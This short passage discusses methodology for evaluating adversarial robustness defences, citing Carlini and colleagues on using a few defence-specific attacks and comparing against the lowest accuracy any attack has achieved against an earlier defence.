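A long table of similar attacks adds little. Carlini and colleagues prefer a few different attacks, each tuned to the defence. Comparisons with an earlier defence should also use the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it. If the original paper reported 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80%, the comparison should use 80%.
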